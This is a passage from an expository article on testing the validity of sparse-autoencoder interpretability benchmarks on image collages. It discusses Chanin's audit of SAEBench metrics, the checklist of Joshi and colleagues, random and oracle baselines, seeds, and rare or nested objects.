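Collages would allow much cleaner edits. A program could replace the ruby in a collage with an emerald, without using an image-editing model, and leave every pixel outside that space unchanged. Fel and colleagues' benchmark does not include this test, which would combine the collages' complete labels with Klotz and colleagues' check that units respond to the right change.

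## How to test the benchmark itself

Researchers can test a benchmark, like any measuring instrument, before relying on its results. Psychologists and educators use validity theory to test questionnaires and exams, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to machine learning.

### Reliability and construct validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same answer. It has construct validity if it captures what it claims to measure, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats as the basic requirement for any measuring system. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that graded dictionary methods by the length of their names would give the same grades every time, but those grades would be unrelated to concepts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a benchmark gives reproducible scores but covers only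 part of what it claims to measure. The collages may have this fault because they contain no rare or nested objects.

To test whether the collage benchmark is valid, one can check whether its images cover the situations that matter (content validity) and whether its score predicts success on photographs (criterion validity). One can also check whether the score agrees with other measures of recovery (convergent evidence) and whether it is unaffected by irrelevant factors, such as the size of the dictionary (discriminant evidence).

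None of this is possible without first defining the concept to be measured, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out. "Recovering the true concepts" could mean that a unit fires on the right images, that its atom points in the right direction, or both. The protocol below uses the strict reading, which requires one unit per object with the right activations and the right atom, up to order and scale.

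Benchmark makers often skip such checks. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### An audit of SAE benchmarks

The most thorough test of this kind so far is *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) by David Chanin. It concerns language models, not images. Chanin audited six metrics from the standard test suite for SAEs, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SAEBench*. Three of the six also work on simulated vectors, where he could compare them with the truth:

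- Sparse probing trains a classifier on the few units that best predict a property, and measures its accuracy.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related classes, such as professions. It then silences the units that matter most to one classifier and checks whether that one suffers more than the others.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) trains a classifier on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male. It then silences the units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

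Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the simulated vectors of SynthSAEBench, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. He added three deliberately degraded SAEs, two with random weights and one with its atoms shuffled among the units, and an oracle with the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. He then calculated the rank correlation between each metric and the true quality of the atoms. A value of 1 means that the metric puts the SAEs in the right order, and −1 that it reverses the order. These are the results for the 35 trained SAEs:

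| Metric | Few units | More units | Most units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4 or 16 units) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100 or 500 units) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP on features outside the SAE's coverage | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR (10, 100 or 500 units) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing did best overall. TPP was useless at its usual setting of ten units. At every setting, it tracked the atoms' quality more closely on features the SAEs were not expected to have learned. SCR ranked the SAEs roughly correctly at ten units but in roughly reverse order at 500.

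SCR at ten units had a higher rank correlation (0.65) than sparse probing with 16 units (0.49), but it scored the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Rank correlation alone would not have shown this flaw. Sparse probing can give nearly perfect detection scores to SAEs with quite inaccurate atoms. With 16 units, its accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, although the average cosine between their atoms and the true directions ranged only from 0.56 to 0.79.

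Chanin repeated the shuffled-atom control on a real SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing scored 0.858 before the shuffle and 0.857 after it, and the automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Both metrics are reliable, varying by about half a percent or less when he rescored an unchanged SAE, but they barely changed when every atom was wrong. RAVEL, an editing score, did respond to the shuffle, falling from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR fell from 0.208 to about zero. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but its fall from 0.046 to 0.004 is not much larger than its spread of 0.029 between repeats. The collage accuracy would fail this control completely, because its formula contains only activations.

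Chanin also scored SAEs throughout training. With 500 units silenced, the TPP and SCR scores got worse as training went on, which would imply that training harms an SAE. The TPP score worsened even though it was fairly reliable, with repeats at this setting differing by only about 3%. In another test, he trained four similar variants of one SAE from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants with confidence, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On many of the other scores, a different variant scored best for each seed.

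Chanin advises against using TPP and SCR. His case against SCR is strong, but one of his arguments is weak. On altered versions of the simulation, SCR's correlation with atom quality at ten units ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, which he considers too large a swing to be sampling noise. But each correlation was computed from only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation for five randomly ordered items is typically 0.5 away from zero.

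Chanin, a critic of SAEBench, is also one of its co-authors. Its other maintainers do not appear to have published a reply. The inventors of TPP had also checked, in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), whether scores improve during training. In the audit, TPP scores improved when ten or fewer units were silenced and declined when 50 or more were, so the result of this check can depend on how many units are silenced.

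### The checklist of Joshi and colleagues

Joshi and colleagues turned their tests of MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement into ten pieces of advice:

1. Divide the number of units by the number of samples. Above 0.1, do not trust MCC.
2. Report what random or constant units would score.
3. Find out whether the factors are independent, and whether there are as many units as factors, more or fewer.
4. With independent factors and equal numbers, use any of the three metrics.
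5. With correlated factors, prefer R².
6. With more units than factors, use several metrics and compare the result with a representation that has equal numbers.
7. For other cases, consult their table of which metric has which property. No metric has all of them.
8. Do not take a high MCC as proof of recovery if there are many units per sample or the factors are correlated.
9. Do not take a high DCI score as proof if there are more units than factors and the units are linear mixes.
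10. Do not expect any metric that compares variables in pairs to notice that several factors jointly determine another.

By the criteria on this list, all three metrics would be acceptable for the collages, because the ratio of units to test collages is 0.01 (20 to 2,000), the numbers of units and objects are equal, and the objects are nearly independent. But R² cannot detect linear mixing, so it is too weak a test of recovery in the strict sense, even when factors are correlated, where it is the list's preferred metric.

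Random units are also a better baseline than constant ones. A constant doesn't correlate with anything, and on the collages it would only reproduce the majority-class rate. A protocol for collages also has to cover the images, the training and the step from a score to a conclusion about photographs, which the checklist leaves out.

### Baselines, a ceiling and an oracle

The protocol starts by scoring units with random weights, which have learned nothing. Suppose a collage's embedding is the average of four object vectors, drawn from a set of 20 that have equal length and are at right angles to each other. By a rough calculation, 20 random units would average between 0.81 and 0.82 on the published accuracy measure, because for each object the formula picks the unit that happens to respond to it most. K-means scored about the same on the gems, so if there are 20 gems, it may have done no better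 than random weights.

An untrained copy of each method is a second useful baseline, but it isn't enough for archetypal SAEs. Their atoms start at cluster centres, while the encoder starts with random weights, so an untrained copy would score badly however good its starting atoms were. A fairer control keeps the atoms at those centres and trains only the encoder. If it scored about 0.95, learning the atoms would have contributed nothing.

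The benchmark can also be run on an untrained vision model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2026) reports that SAEs get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores on trained and random language models, and recommends routine random baselines. Even a random network would preserve some information about colour in the collages. A high score with such a network would mean that the benchmark rewards separating coloured shapes, whether or not the vision model has learned any concepts.

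A supervised probe sets the ceiling, and an oracle shows the score a method could reach with the right atoms. Researchers could estimate those atoms by fitting one vector per object to the training labels, then compute the activations with a standard sparse-coding algorithm. If the probe scored 0.99 and this oracle only 0.85, the embeddings would not be simple sums of object vectors, and a low score would be weak evidence against a method that assumes they are.

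### Solutions with known faults

A valid score should fall as a solution gets worse. To test this, researchers can start with perfect units and spoil them by known amounts. Suppose the 20 gems form ten pairs, such as ruby and emerald. The ruby unit's activation is 1 for a ruby plus b for an emerald, the emerald unit does the reverse, and the other pairs are blended in the same way. This gives the following scores:

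| Share of the partner, b | Accuracy | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The accuracy does not change until the blend is equal. With b = 0.75, an emerald alone gives an activation of 0.75 and a ruby alone gives 1, so a threshold between them still detects every ruby. In real embeddings, noise would blur these levels and lower the accuracy sooner. In this noise-free calculation, though, the published score fails the test, and only MCC ranks all five solutions correctly.

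Deleting units one at a time lowers the accuracy by 0.01 for each of 20 gems, so accuracy ranks those solutions in order. Turning the atoms away from the true directions, with the activations held fixed, changes none of the three scores, so testing the atoms requires a separate measure.

### Splits, seeds and dictionary sizes

Researchers should choose each object's unit and threshold on one set of collages and calculate the score on another. With 20 units, a lucky choice raises the score very little, but the effect grows with the size of the dictionary. The two sets should also contain different combinations of objects. With nine objects, one could train on 100 of the 126 possible combinations and test on the other 26, which would show whether a unit still detects its object in new combinations.

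Several training runs are needed to tell a real difference from noise. By Chanin's rule, if the scores from five repeats have a standard deviation of s, two single scores must differ by about 3.9s to be significantly different at the 5% level. A-SAE leads RA-SAE by 0.003 on DINOv2's collages, so s would have to be below 0.0008 for that lead to be significant. Averaging five runs per method lowers the threshold to about 1.5s (the audit gives 1.0s, but its formula yields 1.46s).

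The runs must also start from different atoms. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs end up alike, from stabilisation, where runs that start out different become alike. Fel and colleagues' archetypal runs shared their starting atoms, so they could not show stabilisation. Testing for it on the collages would require computing new cluster centres for each archetypal run.

Scoring details can affect results as much as training does. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that such details together changed automated interpretability scores more than the choice of SAE architecture did. For the collages, one could check whether the methods rank the same with different thresholds, or with F1 instead of accuracy.

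Finally, some tests should use a dictionary of the wrong size. With 20 gems, a dictionary of 10 atoms would show which gems a method merges, and one of 40 or 200 would show whether it splits them. As with the photographs, each result needs to be compared with that of an untrained dictionary of the same size.

### Rare, correlated and nested objects

The generator that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built for simulated vectors could also choose the contents of collages. It draws a normally distributed number for each object and includes the object if the number exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.84, an object appears in 20% of images, and with 2.33, it appears in 1%. If the numbers for ruby and emerald are correlated, the two gems tend to appear together. The number of objects per image also varies, so a method can no longer rely on a fixed count of four.

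In SynthSAEBench, the base frequencies run from 40% down to 0.05%. An object at the lowest frequency would appear in about one of every 2,000 collages, so the benchmark would need around 100,000 collages to show it 50 times, which a program can easily generate. The benchmark would have to score precision and recall rather than accuracy, because always answering "absent" for that object would be right 99.95% of the time.

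Testing for nested concepts requires labels at two levels. For example, an image set could mix gems with birds and label each ruby as both "ruby" and "gem". The best dictionary might then have a unit for each level, or it might have a gem unit that doesn't activate on rubies, like the dog unit that doesn't activate on border collies.

These collages would also test whether the archetypal constraint works well only when objects are mixed evenly. If rubies usually appear with emeralds, an archetypal SAE can't find the ruby direction just by averaging the ruby collages.

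### Checks outside the collages

To check the atoms, researchers can embed each object alone, once in each position of the collage, subtract the mean embedding, and measure the angle between the result and the matched atom. Without the subtraction, an atom would appear to resemble every object a little. Brzozowski and Chung found that cluster centres of DINOv2's embeddings had an average cosine of 0.298 with one another before the mean was subtracted and almost exactly zero afterwards. The vectors fitted for the oracle would be a useful second reference, in case the vision model represents an object differently when it is alone than when it is in a collage.

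The last check compares results on the collages with results on edited photographs. Researchers would train the same methods on photographs, measure how well their units respond when an object is edited out, and see whether the methods that score best on the collages also score best here. With twelve methods, a rank correlation below about 0.6 could easily be chance. The rankings may not agree, since label matching poorly predicted the response to edits in Klotz and colleagues' everyday scenes.

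### What researchers have done so far

Most of these steps exist somewhere, but nobody appears to have published them for the collages.

| Step | What it would rule out | Closest work so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random and untrained units | A score that needs no learning | Klotz and colleagues, on photographs |
| Untrained vision model | A score that reflects only simple image properties | Heap and colleagues, on language models |
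| Supervised probe | Embeddings that lack the information | Klotz and colleagues, on photographs |
| Oracle | A score that penalises the right answer | Chanin, on simulated vectors |
| Known faults | A score that ignores blending | Joshi and colleagues, on hand-built units |
| Separate choice and scoring | Lucky matches | Barin-Pacela and colleagues, new combinations in simulated vectors |
| Several seeds and starts | Luck or a shared start | Brzozowski and Chung, agreement between runs on DINOv2 |
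| Wrong dictionary sizes | Reliance on the known number of objects | Klotz and colleagues, on photographs |
| Rare, correlated and nested objects | Reliance on even mixing | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, on simulated vectors |
| Lone objects | Right activations with wrong atoms | None for this purpose; a proposal |
| Agreement with edits | Success that is peculiar to collages | Klotz and colleagues, labels against edits on photographs |

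Only the steps that mention photographs or DINOv2 have been tried on image embeddings, and none of those experiments measured whether an archetypal SAE finds objects.

### Results that would support or defeat the inference

Suppose the archetypal SAEs scored close to the probe, while random units, the version with frozen atoms and the untrained vision model all scored far lower. Suppose also that the SAEs' atoms lay within a few degrees of the lone objects' vectors, that training from different starts gave the same result, and that the SAEs still scored highest when rubies usually appeared with emeralds. Recovery would then be by far the best explanation of their high score on collages. If the same methods also scored highest on edited photographs, we would have good reason to expect the result to hold for natural images.

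Other results would undermine the inference in different ways. If the version with frozen atoms scored as high as the trained one, the score would be evidence for cluster centres, not for what the SAE learned. If the atoms pointed 35 degrees away from the objects, the method would have recovered the activations but not the dictionary. If the ruby unit responded to both rubies and emeralds on correlated collages, the method would have recovered the objects only because the benchmark mixed them evenly. If the ranking on edited photographs were unrelated to the ranking on collages, the collage score could be accurate and still not show how well methods work in ordinary use.

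It is important to distinguish a failure of the method from a failure of the benchmark. If a method confuses rubies with emeralds on correlated collages, the method has failed and the test is still good. But a score that stays at 1 when someone blends the units is a bad score for any method.

### Which failures matter for which use

One could object that these tests can't help us choose between benchmarks if none passes them all. So far, no metric has had all four properties that Joshi and colleagues require, and even sparse probing, the most reliable type of metric in the audit, gives the same score when the atoms are shuffled.

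A benchmark needs to be valid only for the conclusion it is used to support. Searching a photo library for rubies requires correct activations, so the failures that matter are missed rare objects, false alarms from objects that usually appear together, and thresholds that can't be set without labels. Wrong atoms would do no harm in that search. They are the most serious failure when editing embeddings, and a good detection score does little to rule them out.

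A researcher choosing between SAE designs needs the right ranking more than accurate absolute scores. A high score for random units is therefore tolerable if better methods still score higher, but unequal tuning, shared starting points and too few seeds are not. The claim that a dictionary has found the concepts a vision model uses requires the most testing, including nearly every step and experiments that change the units and observe what the model does.

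Computing time is little reason to skip these steps. Chanin trained 35 simulated SAEs, each with 4,096 units, in under 20 hours on one graphics processor, and a collage dictionary has at most 20 units. A bigger concern is that researchers with eleven checks to choose from will explain away bad results, so they should decide before training which checks their conclusion depends on and what result would count as a failure.
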